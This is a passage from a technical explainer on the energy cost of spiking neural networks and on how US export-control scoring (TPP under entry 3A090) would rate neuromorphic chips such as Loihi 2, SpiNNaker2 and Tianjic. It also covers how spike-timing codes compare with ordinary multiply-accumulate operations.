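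That fourteenfold difference leaves out neuron updates, which NeuroBench doesn't count because the resources they require depend on the circuit. *BrainFreeze* estimates that each update on the first Loihi takes about five arithmetic operations. At that rate, updating the spiking network's 52 neurons would add about 260 operations and nearly double its total. It would still need only about one-seventh as many operations as the ordinary network.

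The benchmark also shows that activity rates can be a poor estimate of how many operations a network needs. In an ordinary network that detects cars and pedestrians, 63% of the neurons' outputs were zero, yet the network still needed 87% of the dense operations. This was partly because layers that rescale the numbers between neurons turned many zeros into other values before the next multiplication.

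### The energy argument for spikes

So far, an accumulate and a MAC have each counted as one operation. Advocates of spiking networks object that an accumulate uses less energy because it involves no multiplication. The figures they usually cite come from Horowitz's 2014 talk, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. As *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) restates them, a floating-point multiplication uses 1.1 to 3.7 picojoules and an addition 0.4 to 0.9, with the higher figures for 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit MAC therefore uses 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 picojoules, about five times as much as an accumulate.

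*Attacking the Spike* (2022) applies these figures to five spiking image networks. By this calculation, the best network needed 0.41 accumulates for each MAC in its non-spiking counterpart and was 12.6 times as efficient. The worst needed 2.87 accumulates per MAC and was still 1.8 times as efficient. A network that keeps all its connections would lose its calculated advantage at about five spikes per neuron.

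The factor of five applies to 32-bit floating-point numbers, but chips often run trained networks with much shorter numbers. By Horowitz's figures for integers, an eight-bit multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and adding the product to a 32-bit running sum uses 0.1, so the MAC uses only three times as much energy as the accumulate.

Memory is a larger problem, because the chip must fetch a weight before adding it. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives the energy use for 16-bit integers on a 45 nm chip: 0.18 picojoules for an addition, 0.62 for a multiplication, 8 for reading a number from a small on-chip memory and 640 for reading one from external memory. For the example layer, the two sets of figures give the following energies per answer, in microjoules (millionths of a joule).

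| Layer | 32-bit floating-point arithmetic only | 16-bit integer arithmetic only | 16-bit arithmetic plus one weight read from on-chip memory per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,000,000 MACs | 4.6 | 0.80 | 8.8 |
| Quiet, 400,000 accumulates | 0.36 | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| Busy, 3,200,000 accumulates | 2.9 | 0.58 | 26 |

In the last column, an accumulate uses 93% as much energy as a MAC. The quiet layer still saves energy, but almost entirely by skipping operations. The busy layer uses less energy than the ordinary one for arithmetic alone, but three times as much when weight reads are included.

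As chip manufacturing has improved, memory access has come to matter more for energy use. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between 45 nm and 7 nm chips, while reading 64 bits from external memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules.

### How quiet a network must be

The table still omits messages between cores and assumes that an ordinary chip rereads each weight every time it uses it, although such chips often read a weight once and use it for many inputs. Several studies have filled these gaps. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) criticized earlier efficiency claims for relying on impractical estimates and tested large spiking networks on two hardware models, one digital and one using analog in-memory computing. Dampfhoffer and colleagues (2023) combined limits on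 spike activity and weight reuse with case studies of Eyeriss, a chip design for ordinary networks, and included both on-chip and external memory.

*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed break-even figures. It pairs each spiking network with an ordinary one that has the same connections and weights and can express the same range of values. Over T time steps, a neuron that signals by its number of spikes can send from zero to T spikes, which gives T + 1 levels. An ordinary neuron needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to express as many. Four levels take three time steps or two bits, and sixteen levels take fifteen time steps or four bits. As precision increases, the number of time steps therefore grows much faster than the number of bits.

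Their main calculation assumes that

- each neuron has 4,096 inputs, and its weights sit in memory on the same core;
- messages travel only to a neighbouring core;
- 80% of the values in the ordinary network are zero, and its chip can skip them;
- sending a spike costs 3 picojoules per bit, a figure for the first Loihi that includes the spike's address, while sending a regular block of data costs 0.25.

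With five time steps and four-bit weights, the spiking network uses less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its neurons spike per step. With eight-bit weights, the limit is 29.7% for a single time step and 8.2% for three. Multiplying each limit by its number of time steps gives roughly 0.25 to 0.3 spikes per neuron per answer, compared with about five under the arithmetic-only method. Even the low-activity example layer, at 0.4 spikes per neuron, exceeds the lower limit.

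Yan and colleagues raised and lowered each energy cost by half. Changing the cost of moving data shifted the 5.7% limit to between 3.41% and 10.80%, but changing the cost of an accumulate or a MAC shifted it by at most 0.05 percentage points. On these assumptions, the multiplication that spikes avoid has almost no effect on which network uses less energy.

The break-even point also depends on how far messages travel. A network with four time steps and 10% activity, as in the quiet example, breaks even when its messages cross an average of 0.46 links between cores. (The average can be below one if some messages never leave their core.) If the chip reads each weight once and keeps it for all four time steps, the limit rises to 0.67. If both chips process 64 inputs at a time and share each weight among them, the limit falls to about 0.05, because weights then use very little energy compared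 with messages.

Yan and colleagues recorded the activity of trained networks and put it into their formulas. They tested an image network called VGG16 on two datasets with three to eight time steps, twelve cases in all. The spiking version used less energy in only one case, by 1.3%, with three time steps and an accuracy of 82%. With seven time steps on the same dataset, both versions reached 93%, but the spiking one used 2.2 times as much energy.

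Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did worse. In tests on short English texts, at least 30% of the neurons spiked per step, too many for skipping to save energy overall. The spiking versions used about 1.5 times as much energy as their non-spiking counterparts with three time steps, and nearly 3.8 times as much with fifteen. A spiking version of Llama-2, a language model with seven billion weights, also used about 3.8 times as much with fifteen steps.

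### The case for spikes after these corrections

These energies are calculated, and they depend heavily on how much more energy it takes to send a spike than regular data. The figure for spikes comes from the first Loihi, while the figure for regular data comes from Yan and colleagues' own measurements on a different 22 nm design. With these figures, sparse messages take twelve times as much energy per bit. When Yan and colleagues changed that ratio to four, the spiking network used less energy in eleven of the twelve VGG16 cases instead of one. When they set the two figures equal, it used less in all twelve. A chip designer who found a way to deliver spikes with less energy could therefore reverse most of their results for image networks. The formulas also ignore the energy needed to schedule irregular events, which favours spikes.

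The 5.7% limit applies to networks that encode values in the number of spikes. A code that sends at most one spike per neuron and encodes the value in its timing did better in seven of the same twelve cases, with the original message overhead.

Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable results in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*. They designed an energy estimate that doesn't depend on a specific chip. By this estimate, their spiking networks were six to eight times as efficient as ordinary ones on static, dynamic and event-based data. But if the energy needed to send a message can determine the result in eleven cases out of twelve, a hardware-independent estimate can't establish how much energy a given chip would save.

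*Attacking the Spike* acknowledges that its figures leave out data movement, but argues that this makes spiking chips look worse than they are, citing reports that neuromorphic chips use 10 to 276 times less energy than conventional processors. Such comparisons include memory and messages if they measure the whole system, but they also include every other difference between the machines, such as a GPU's poor efficiency when it handles one small input at a time, as in the gesture test on SpiNNaker2.

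*A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites savings of up to a thousandfold and attributes them largely to sparse activity and to ignoring parts of the input that stay the same. This is consistent with the calculations above, where nearly all of the saving comes from skipped operations. It also suggests that savings will be largest for inputs that rarely change, such as the view of a fixed camera. There is less reason to expect such large savings from a language model, which has to process new text at every step.

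## How the US chip threshold would rate the three chips

Under the US export rule, a chip's score depends on how many MACs it could perform each second with every unit busy, regardless of its energy use or the network it runs. Based on what their circuits can do, Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic all score below 70. The rule's lowest cut-off is 1,600, and an Nvidia H100, a GPU that companies use to train large AI models, scores about 16,000. Spiking hardware comes near the cut-offs only if an official accepts advertised speeds that seem to include skipped operations, or adds up the scores of all the chips on a large circuit board.

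### The formula

The rule is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that may need a licence before export. An agency of the US Department of Commerce maintains the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the entry in full and defines total processing performance (TPP) as

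TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions. The 2 matches the way datasheets count MACs, so a datasheet's TOPS figure times the bit length usually gives the score directly. The imaginary chip from earlier, with 10,000 eight-bit MAC units at a billion cycles per second, scores 2 × 10 × 8 = 160. It would need 300,000 such units to reach 4,800.

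Technical notes settle most of the cases in which two people might calculate different scores.

- Peak speed is the theoretical maximum, and the bureau assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The imaginary chip scores 160 even though its units do useful work in only 40% of cycles.
- The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. A 16-bit input times a four-bit weight counts as 16 bits. The width of the running sum doesn't matter.
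- If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting score applies.
- If a chip has several processing units, their scores add up.
- If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the score uses its speed on dense ones. (A matrix is a table of numbers, such as a layer's weights, and a sparse matrix contains many zeros.) A chip that runs twice as fast by skipping half the weights gets no extra points for it.

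Performance density is the TPP divided by the die area. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, count towards that area. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, these transistors typically mean a manufacturing process of 16 nm or below. The area includes memory within the logic die but not separate memory stacks beside it.

### The cut-offs

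For chips that their makers design or market for data centres, the entry has two tiers.

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | upper (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | lower (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | lower (3A090.b) |

The density test stops a buyer from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip scores 4,800 on an 800 mm² die, for a density of 6. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would score only 1,600, but its density would still be 6, so all three would be in the upper tier.

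Under the two tests together, a single 800 mm² die must score just under 2,400 or lower to stay out of both tiers. At 2,400, its density is 3, which puts it in the lower tier.

A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt if it scores below 4,800. CSET expects officials to check for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and to consider how the maker advertises the chip. If the three spiking chips score as low as the calculations below suggest, none of them needs this exemption, but a larger successor might.

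The entry also lists the chip types it includes, such as GPUs, in-memory processors and "neural processors". A neural processor still needs a licence under 3A090 only if it reaches the cut-offs. The list prevents a maker from arguing that a brain-inspired chip is the wrong kind of product, but it doesn't include a way to count spikes.

### Spiking units in the 2022 wording

In the first version of the entry, from October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) included a rule for counting the operations of "primitive computational units". Its examples of these units included MAC units, artificial neurons, memristor devices and "spiking units". Under the rule, a unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated its output from N inputs. The example neuron with three inputs performs three multiplications and two additions, which make five operations, or 2 × 3 − 1.

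This formula was ambiguous. Each modifiable weight also counted as an input, so on a literal reading, three signals and three weights made N equal to six and the total eleven. The text also did not specify whether a silent input counted. Only one input spiked in step 3 of the example, so the neuron could be said to have updated its output from either one input or three.

The 2022 entry also applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Hala Point moves 5 terabytes per second between chips, or about 4 gigabytes per second for each of its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the minimum, so Loihi 2 would have been exempt regardless of how an official counted its operations.

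The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced this version a year later. A commenter had pointed out that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and adopted TPP, which counts only MACs. It also dropped the transfer speed test. According to CSET, Nvidia had designed special chips for China to get around that test.

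The bureau removed the list of primitive computational units along with the old formula. It gave clarity as its reason, so the change is weak evidence that it wanted to exempt spiking chips. In 2022 the rule counted analog chips' operations per second as if they were eight bits long, but the current entry refers to chips with "digital processing units". An analog spiking system such as BrainScaleS therefore no longer has an obvious score, though the old wording prescribed one.

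### What is in force in late 2026

Officials have since changed who needs a licence more than what the score measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review.

On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended the licence requirement worldwide but which the government never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores the earlier requirements for three groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also adds Indonesia,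 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, and reports that the rule removes two licence exceptions that still appear in the February 2025 text.

The bureau's summary of the November rule mentions no change to the TPP formula or to the cut-offs for chips, so the scores below are based on the February 2025 wording.

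The November rule uses TPP for a new purpose. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send listed chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Linked data centres can reach that total together. The control applies to chips already listed in 3A090 and to related products, so a data centre full of chips below the cut-offs would not by itself trigger it.

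The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP each. At eight bits, each H100 would perform about a thousand trillion MACs per second. Its TPP is more than three times the upper cut-off.

### Scores from MAC units

SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic are the easier chips to rate, because both contain hardware for ordinary neural networks.

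SpiNNaker2's MAC arrays can complete 9,728 eight-bit MACs per clock cycle. At 400 MHz, the top speed in the published design, that is 3.9 trillion per second, which gives a score of 62. In 16-bit mode the arrays complete a quarter as many MACs and each counts twice as much, so the score would be 31. The higher score applies. The Arm processors also count, and would add about 4 points if each could complete one 32-bit MAC per cycle, for a total of 66.

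(The 2022 rule also created a much lower limit, in entry 3A991, for anti-terrorism controls on exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. It began at 8 TOPS, and SpiNNaker2's arrays reach 7.8.)

At 200 MHz, the lowest speed in the design, the arrays would score only 31. It is also hard to choose a clock speed for rating central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. CSET found in a later analysis that CPU makers rarely publish a TOPS figure, and that the bureau had not settled whether to use a CPU's base speed or the higher speed it can reach temporarily. CSET calculated the figure by multiplying the operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, using the highest advertised speed at which all cores can run together if the maker gave one. This calculation assumes that data is always ready and that no operation has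 to wait for another.

By this method, 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to qualify for an expedited licence, and three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip for a full one, although CSET thinks the bureau probably didn't intend to control CPUs. The method works for SpiNNaker2, whose MAC arrays have a known width and clock, but not for Loihi 2's neuron cores, which have no shared clock. Anyone rating Loihi 2 must rely on Intel's published rates or measure the chip themselves.

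Tianjic's published efficiency in ordinary mode is 1.278 trillion operations per second per watt, which at eight bits gives about 10 points per watt. The chip on the bicycle typically used 0.4 watts, so it would score 4 points. Its peak is probably somewhat higher, but at this efficiency it would have to draw more than 150 watts to reach 1,600.

### When an accumulate might count as a MAC

Entry 3A090 defines a MAC as D = A × B + C. When an all-or-nothing spike arrives, the chip computes only A + C. A strict reader could conclude that this doesn't count as a MAC, especially since the rule takes the bit length from the inputs to a multiplication, which the chip doesn't perform. A less strict reader could reply that the spike stands for the number one, so the chip has computed A × 1 + C without a multiplier.

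Loihi 2 would still score above zero under the strict reading, because its neuron equation, v[t] = λᵥ v[t−1] + u[t], has the form of the rule's MAC, with the old potential as A, the decay factor as B and the current as C. Intel's figure of 240 trillion neuron operations per second for Hala Point equals about 208 billion per chip. If each operation were a MAC on 32-bit numbers, Loihi 2 would score 13.

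Under the less strict reading, Hala Point's 380 trillion synapses per second count as 330 billion MACs per second for each chip, which gives a score of 5.3 at eight bits. Graded spikes can be up to 32 bits wide, and if the chip could process them at the same rate, the score would rise to 21. Adding the 13 points from neuron operations gives a generous maximum of 34.

The case for applying the strict reading is weaker for Loihi 2 than for the first Loihi, because Loihi 2 can multiply a graded spike by a weight. The rule covers what the chip could do at its peak, so it doesn't matter if a particular user sends only all-or-nothing spikes. Intel doesn't state the conditions for its published rate, so it is uncertain whether graded spikes run that fast.

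The choice matters even less for the other two chips. SpiNNaker2 normally adds its weights on the Arm processors, which contribute at most a few points. Tianjic uses the same circuits for both modes, so an official shouldn't add its two scores together. Its 649 billion synaptic operations per second per watt also come to about 10 points per watt.

### Hala Point's two speeds

Intel gives a figure of 20 quadrillion operations per second for ordinary neural networks on Hala Point. That is 17.4 TOPS for each of the system's 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, so at eight bits the chip scores 139 instead of 5.3.

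The two speeds can't both describe operations that the machine actually performs on connections. Twenty quadrillion operations per second are ten quadrillion MACs per second, about 26 times the 380 trillion synapses per second that Intel gives as the machine's capacity.

Intel's published conditions for its efficiency test would explain the difference. With all its connections, the test network would have needed about 62 billion MACs per step. Because Intel kept a tenth of the connections and had a tenth of the neurons active, the network needed about 620 million synaptic operations per step. To reach ten quadrillion dense-equivalent MACs per second, the machine would have to complete about 161,000 steps per second. It would then perform about 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, well within its stated capacity.

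Even with only a tenth of the neurons active, the machine would need to perform a quadrillion synaptic operations per second to reach its advertised speed if all the connections were in place, which is more than twice its capacity. The advertised speed therefore seems to include operations for both the connections that Intel removed and the neurons that stayed silent.

The note on dense matrices supports the lower figure. If every connection exists and every neuron spikes, the chip has nothing to skip and can process at most 330 billion synapses per second. An official might still use the advertised speed, because the bureau assumes that a chip's peak is the highest speed its maker claims. The whole of Hala Point would score about 6,100 using the lower figure, less than half as much as one H100, and 160,000 using the advertised speed, as much as ten H100s.

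The same question applies to SpiNNcloud's system. The provider's claimed speed, divided across 90 boards of 48 chips each, is 69 TOPS per chip, which gives a score of 556 at eight bits.

No similar figure exists for Tianjic, but anyone could calculate one. If Tianjic ran at its full synaptic rate on a network with the same connectivity and activity as Intel's test, a dense-equivalent count would multiply its score by 100, to between 400 and 1,000. A user who made the network a tenth as active could claim a score ten times higher still. The same procedure would raise Loihi 2's score from 5.3 to 530 and then to 5,300, above the upper cut-off, without any change to the chip, though in practice neuron updates and messages would slow it down before then. A score that varies this much with the customer's network is no use for deciding whether a chip may be exported.

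| What counts | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 | Tianjic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACs only; an accumulate counts as nothing | at most 13, from neuron operations | 62 to 66 | about 4 to 10 |
| Each synaptic operation counts as a MAC | 5 to 34 | 62 to 66 | about 4 to 10 |
| Dense-equivalent operations | 139, from Hala Point's advertised speed | 556, if the provider's claim counts skipped operations | 400 to 1,000 in a network as sparse as Intel's test |

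Every score in the table is below 1,600, so a single Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 or Tianjic would be outside both tiers under any of these counts.

### Several chips on one board

Makers sometimes sell several chips together. CSET explains that the rule treats all the chips on one circuit board as a single product, because its definition of an integrated circuit covers multiple packages on a shared board.

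SpiNNaker2 is a closer case. A board of 48 chips scores about 3,000 from its MAC arrays, or 3,200 with the Arm processors. A modern data-centre product with that score would be in the lower tier at a density of 1.6. However, GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process uses planar transistors, so the board has no countable die area, and calculating its density would mean dividing by zero. The rule doesn't address this case. CSET describes density as a way to separate newer, more efficient chips from older ones, which suggests that a 22 nm board should be exempt unless its score reaches 4,800.

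Under the provider's claim, the same board would score about 26,700, which is higher than an H100's score and would put it in the upper tier. How a company advertises a spiking system can therefore affect the system's legal status, at least until someone checks how many MAC units it contains.

A board with 25 Tianjic chips, the published count, would score at most about 260. A board would need more than 900 Loihi 2 chips to reach 4,800 with synaptic operations at eight bits. At the advertised speed, 35 chips would be enough, and 12 would reach the lower tier because each chip would have a density of about 4.5.

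The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that it rates computers under this system by the performance of a single chip, so a machine made of several boards doesn't get a combined score under 3A090. Hala Point's status depends on whether any of its components reaches the cut-offs.

### Idle neurons do not lower a score

TPP measures a chip's capacity, so the fact that most neurons in a spiking chip are silent most of the time does not lower its score. Loihi 2 scores 5.3 whether 1% or 100% of its neurons spike, and an H100 scores 16,000 even when it is unused.

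Loihi 2's score is low because the chip has little hardware for arithmetic. Each neuron core can process about 2.7 billion synapses per second, while the array in a SpiNNaker2 core can perform 25.6 billion MACs per second. Intel's designers expected few spikes and used much of the chip for memory, message routing and programmable neurons. If they added more circuits for processing weights, the score would rise, even if customers' networks produced very few spikes.

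Sparse activity affects how much a chip can do with a given score. Suppose an ordinary chip with score D runs a network that needs M MACs per answer. At b bits, the chip performs D ÷ 2b trillion MACs per second, so its speed in trillions of answers per second is

D ÷ (2b × M)

A spiking version of the network needs s × T × c × M synaptic operations per answer, by the formula for a layer given earlier. If a spiking chip has score R, with each synaptic operation counted as a MAC of the same bit length, its speed is

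R ÷ (2b × s × T × c × M)

For the spiking chip to be at least as fast, the second expression must be no smaller than the first. M and 2b cancel, which leaves

s × T × c ≤ R ÷ D

The product on the left is the number of synaptic operations that replace one MAC. A spiking chip with a hundredth of the score must therefore run a network that needs at most one synaptic operation per hundred MACs.

The table applies this condition to an H100, with D equal to 16,000. The last two columns give the highest activity rate allowed for a network that needs four time steps.

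| Spiking chip | Score (R) | Limit on s × T × c | Activity rate with all connections | Activity rate with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, one chip | 5.3 | 0.00033 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| An imaginary 800 mm² data-centre chip just below the lower tier | 2,399 | 0.15 | 3.7% | 37% |

One Loihi 2 could match an H100 on a network that keeps all its connections only if each neuron spiked no more than about once in every 3,000 answers. Few useful networks could work that way. The limit for the imaginary chip is about one spike per neuron in every seven answers.

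The networks described earlier still exceed it. The quiet example layer has a product of 0.4. The spiking transformers that Yan and colleagues tested have at least 30% activity, so their product over three steps with all connections is at least 0.9. A chip that ran such a network as fast as an H100 would need a score of at least 14,400, three times the upper cut-off. For networks this active, the rule would cover a spiking chip before its speed came close to an H100's.

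The condition leaves out neuron updates and messages between cores. It also assumes that the model fits in the spiking chip's memory and that the ordinary chip does not skip zeros. These simplifications all favour the spiking chip. If the ordinary chip could skip half of its MACs, the limits in the table would be half as high.

The limits are also based on both chips using the same share of their peak speed, but correcting this could raise them. They would double if the ordinary chip achieved 40% and the spiking chip 80%, which could happen in a case like the gesture test on SpiNNaker2.

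The condition is also a reason to prefer counting each synaptic operation as a MAC. If accumulates counted as nothing, a chip with all-or-nothing spikes and no multipliers could score zero and still run large networks, so its score would not be an upper limit on its capability.

### A larger Loihi 2

Part of the difference from the H100 is due to size. Loihi 2 measures 31 mm², while the largest single dies that chipmakers make are around 800 mm², which is enough room for nearly 26 copies of Loihi 2.

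If each synaptic operation counts as an eight-bit MAC, the larger chip would score about 136. A generous maximum that includes 32-bit graded spikes and neuron operations would be about 890. The design's density would be 0.17 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so a version the size of a large GPU would still be well below 1,600.

At Hala Point's advertised speed, however, the larger chip would score nearly 3,600, with a density of 4.5. If Intel marketed it for data centres, it would be in the lower tier. Whether the chip needed a licence would depend on which of Intel's two speeds an official used. The note on dense matrices is again a reason to use the lower speed.

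With a score of 136, the larger chip could match an H100 only if s × T × c were at most 0.0085. Intel's test network had a product of 0.01 for a single time step, so at its full synaptic rate the chip could run that network at about 85% of the speed of an H100 that skipped nothing. At the speed Intel advertises, which uses about a quarter of the full synaptic rate, it would reach 22%.

Among the published figures for the three chips, this is the most favourable case for high performance at a low score, but the test network performed no task. The larger chip could also hold only about 430 million uncompressed eight-bit weights. To run a capable model with this performance, a developer would need a network that stays accurate when it uses about one connection in a hundred, and a way to spread it over many chips without communication between them cancelling the advantage.

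## What the timing of a spike can carry

A low-scoring spiking chip can match a much larger ordinary chip only if its network performs far fewer synaptic operations than the MACs they replace. The number of synaptic operations depends on how many spikes a neuron uses to send one number. A rate code sends the number as a count of spikes, so a precise number takes many. A time code also uses the time of each spike. In the sparsest version, each neuron sends at most one spike per answer, so the synaptic operations never outnumber the MACs an ordinary chip would perform.

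### Three ways to send the number 200

Suppose a neuron must send the number 200 to 1,000 neurons in the next layer. The number is an eight-bit value, so it could be any whole number from 0 to 255.

With a rate code, the neuron spikes in 200 out of 255 time steps, and each receiving neuron adds the same weight 200 times.

With binary-weighted spikes, a spike is worth 128 in step 1, 64 in step 2, and so on down to 1 in step 8. To send the value 200, which is 128 + 64 + 8, a neuron spikes in steps 1, 2 and 5.

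With a first-spike code, usually called time-to-first-spike, the neuron sends one spike in one of 256 time slots, using earlier slots for larger numbers. If slot 0 stands for 255 and slot 255 for 0, the neuron sends 200 as a spike in slot 55. Some designs send no spike for zero.

| Code | Time steps | Spikes for 200 | Most spikes for any number | Synaptic operations for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
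| Rate | 255 | 200 | 255 | 200,000 |
| Binary-weighted | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3,000 |
| First-spike | 256 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

An ordinary chip would need 1,000 MACs. Each extra bit of precision doubles the delay of the rate code and the first-spike code, but adds only one step to the binary-weighted code.

Stöckl and Maass (2020), in *Optimized spiking neurons classify images with high accuracy through temporal coding*, designed a neuron that produces binary-weighted spikes. In each step, the neuron compares its potential with that step's value. If the potential is at least as large, the neuron spikes and subtracts the value. The potential starts at 200, falls to 72 and then to 8, stays at 8 for two steps, and reaches zero in step 5.

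The receiving neuron has to scale its weight w in the same way, adding 128w, 64w and 8w to get 200w. Because the factors are powers of two, a digital chip can do this by shifting the bits of the weight. Multiplier circuits also add shifted copies of a number, so the chip is performing an ordinary multiplication spread over eight steps. It saves work at each step where the bit is zero.

### How a ramp replaces a multiplication

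A first-spike code needs only one event per connection because the spike's timing supplies the factor that multiplies the weight. In *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron*, Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2023) use a neuron in which an arriving spike adds its weight to the slope at which the potential rises, rather than to the potential itself.

The neuron from the beginning has weights 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 and inputs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. If each input x arrives as a spike at time 1 − x, in a window from time 0 to time 1, the three spikes occur at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

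| Time | Slope | Rise in potential | Potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The potential at time 1 is 0.71, exactly what the ordinary neuron computed with three MACs. Each input j has contributed its weight times the time since its spike:

V = Σ wⱼ (1 − tⱼ) = Σ wⱼ xⱼ

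The neuron must now send 0.71 to the next layer in the same code. From time 1, its potential rises with a slope of 1 until it reaches a threshold, here also 1. That takes 0.29, so the neuron spikes at 1.29. The next layer reads its potentials at time 2, so the ramp that this spike starts will run for 0.71. If the sum had been negative, the potential would not have reached the threshold before time 2 and the neuron would not have spiked, just as a ReLU outputs zero for a negative input.

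There are three synaptic operations here, one for each MAC, but this count leaves out whatever makes the potential rise between spikes.

### What a digital chip still has to compute

On an analog chip the rise takes no arithmetic, because a steady current charges a capacitor at a steady rate. Other physical processes can also replace the arithmetic. *Lapis* (2026) reports that *Otters* (2025), a spiking transformer with optical parts, uses the natural decay of an optoelectronic device as the time-dependent factor.

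A digital chip has to imitate the ramp. It can store a slope and a potential for each neuron and add the slope to the potential in every time step. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 256 slots, this takes up to a million additions to the slopes, one per connection, and 256,000 additions to the potentials. The rise to the threshold takes up to another 256,000 additions and as many comparisons. None of these operations is a multiplication, but a count of synaptic operations includes only the first million. The number of uncounted additions depends on the number of slots, not the number of inputs. With 100 inputs per neuron instead of 1,000, the uncounted additions would outnumber the synaptic operations by five to one.

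Alternatively, the chip can multiply each weight by a factor that depends on the spike's timing. In *Matterhorn* (2026), another spiking transformer, each arriving spike adds its weight times T − t, the time left in the window. Computed as written, this takes one MAC per spike and connection. Since all spikes in the same time step share the factor T − t, a chip could add up their weights first and multiply once per neuron for that step.

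A chip with graded spikes, such as Loihi 2, could instead send the number 200 as the value of a single spike, without using 256 time slots. On such a chip, a first-spike code avoids multiplications but requires a long wait and many neuron updates.

### What Maass proved

The claim that spiking neurons are more powerful than ordinary ones goes back to *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997), which compared how many neurons of each kind it takes to compute certain functions.

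One function takes n numbers and checks whether any two are equal. The output must be 1 if at least two are equal and 0 if every pair is at least 1 apart. In all other cases, either answer is allowed. If each number is encoded as the time of a spike, a single spiking neuron can compute this function, needing only a threshold that two simultaneous spikes can cross but two well-separated ones cannot. An ordinary network whose neurons apply a smooth S-shaped function needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units, which are the neurons between input and output.

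Real neurons usually need more than two simultaneous spikes to fire, so Maass also analysed a version in which two groups of three inputs must coincide. With 10,000 inputs, an ordinary network needs at least 1,663 hidden units to compute the same function as one spiking neuron. If each of those units were connected to every input, the network would need about 16.6 million MACs, compared with 10,000 synaptic operations for the spiking neuron.

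He also proved that a network of suitable spiking neurons can imitate any network of simple threshold neurons with only proportionally more neurons, and can approximate any continuous function. So spiking networks never need many more neurons than threshold networks, and for some functions they need far fewer.

The proofs depend on several assumptions.

- The inputs already arrive as precisely timed spikes, and the proofs count neurons rather than operations, time or energy.
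- Most of the analysis uses neurons without noise. The check for equal numbers tolerates small timing errors because the function allows either answer in doubtful cases. Maass (1997), in *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons*, extended the approximation result to noisy neurons, but noise still limits what they can compute with continuous inputs.
- The shape of a spike's effect matters. If it is a rectangular pulse, no network of any size can check whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃. The effect needs a stretch that rises steadily, like the ramp above.
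- For a related function, which detects whether both members of any given pair of inputs are active, the neuron needs a separately tuned delay for each pair.

The comparison is also only with other neural networks. An ordinary processor can find equal numbers by sorting them, which for 10,000 numbers takes far fewer than 16.6 million steps. The theorem also doesn't establish how often useful tasks require functions of this kind. The image networks described next don't test this, because they copy an ordinary network neuron by neuron and use spike times only to send its values. *Lapis* similarly observes that transformer designers rarely use firing times to compare tokens, the pieces into which a transformer divides its input. Transformers spend much of their work on such comparisons, so this is a natural place to look for the advantage Maass found.

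### Time-coded networks that classify images

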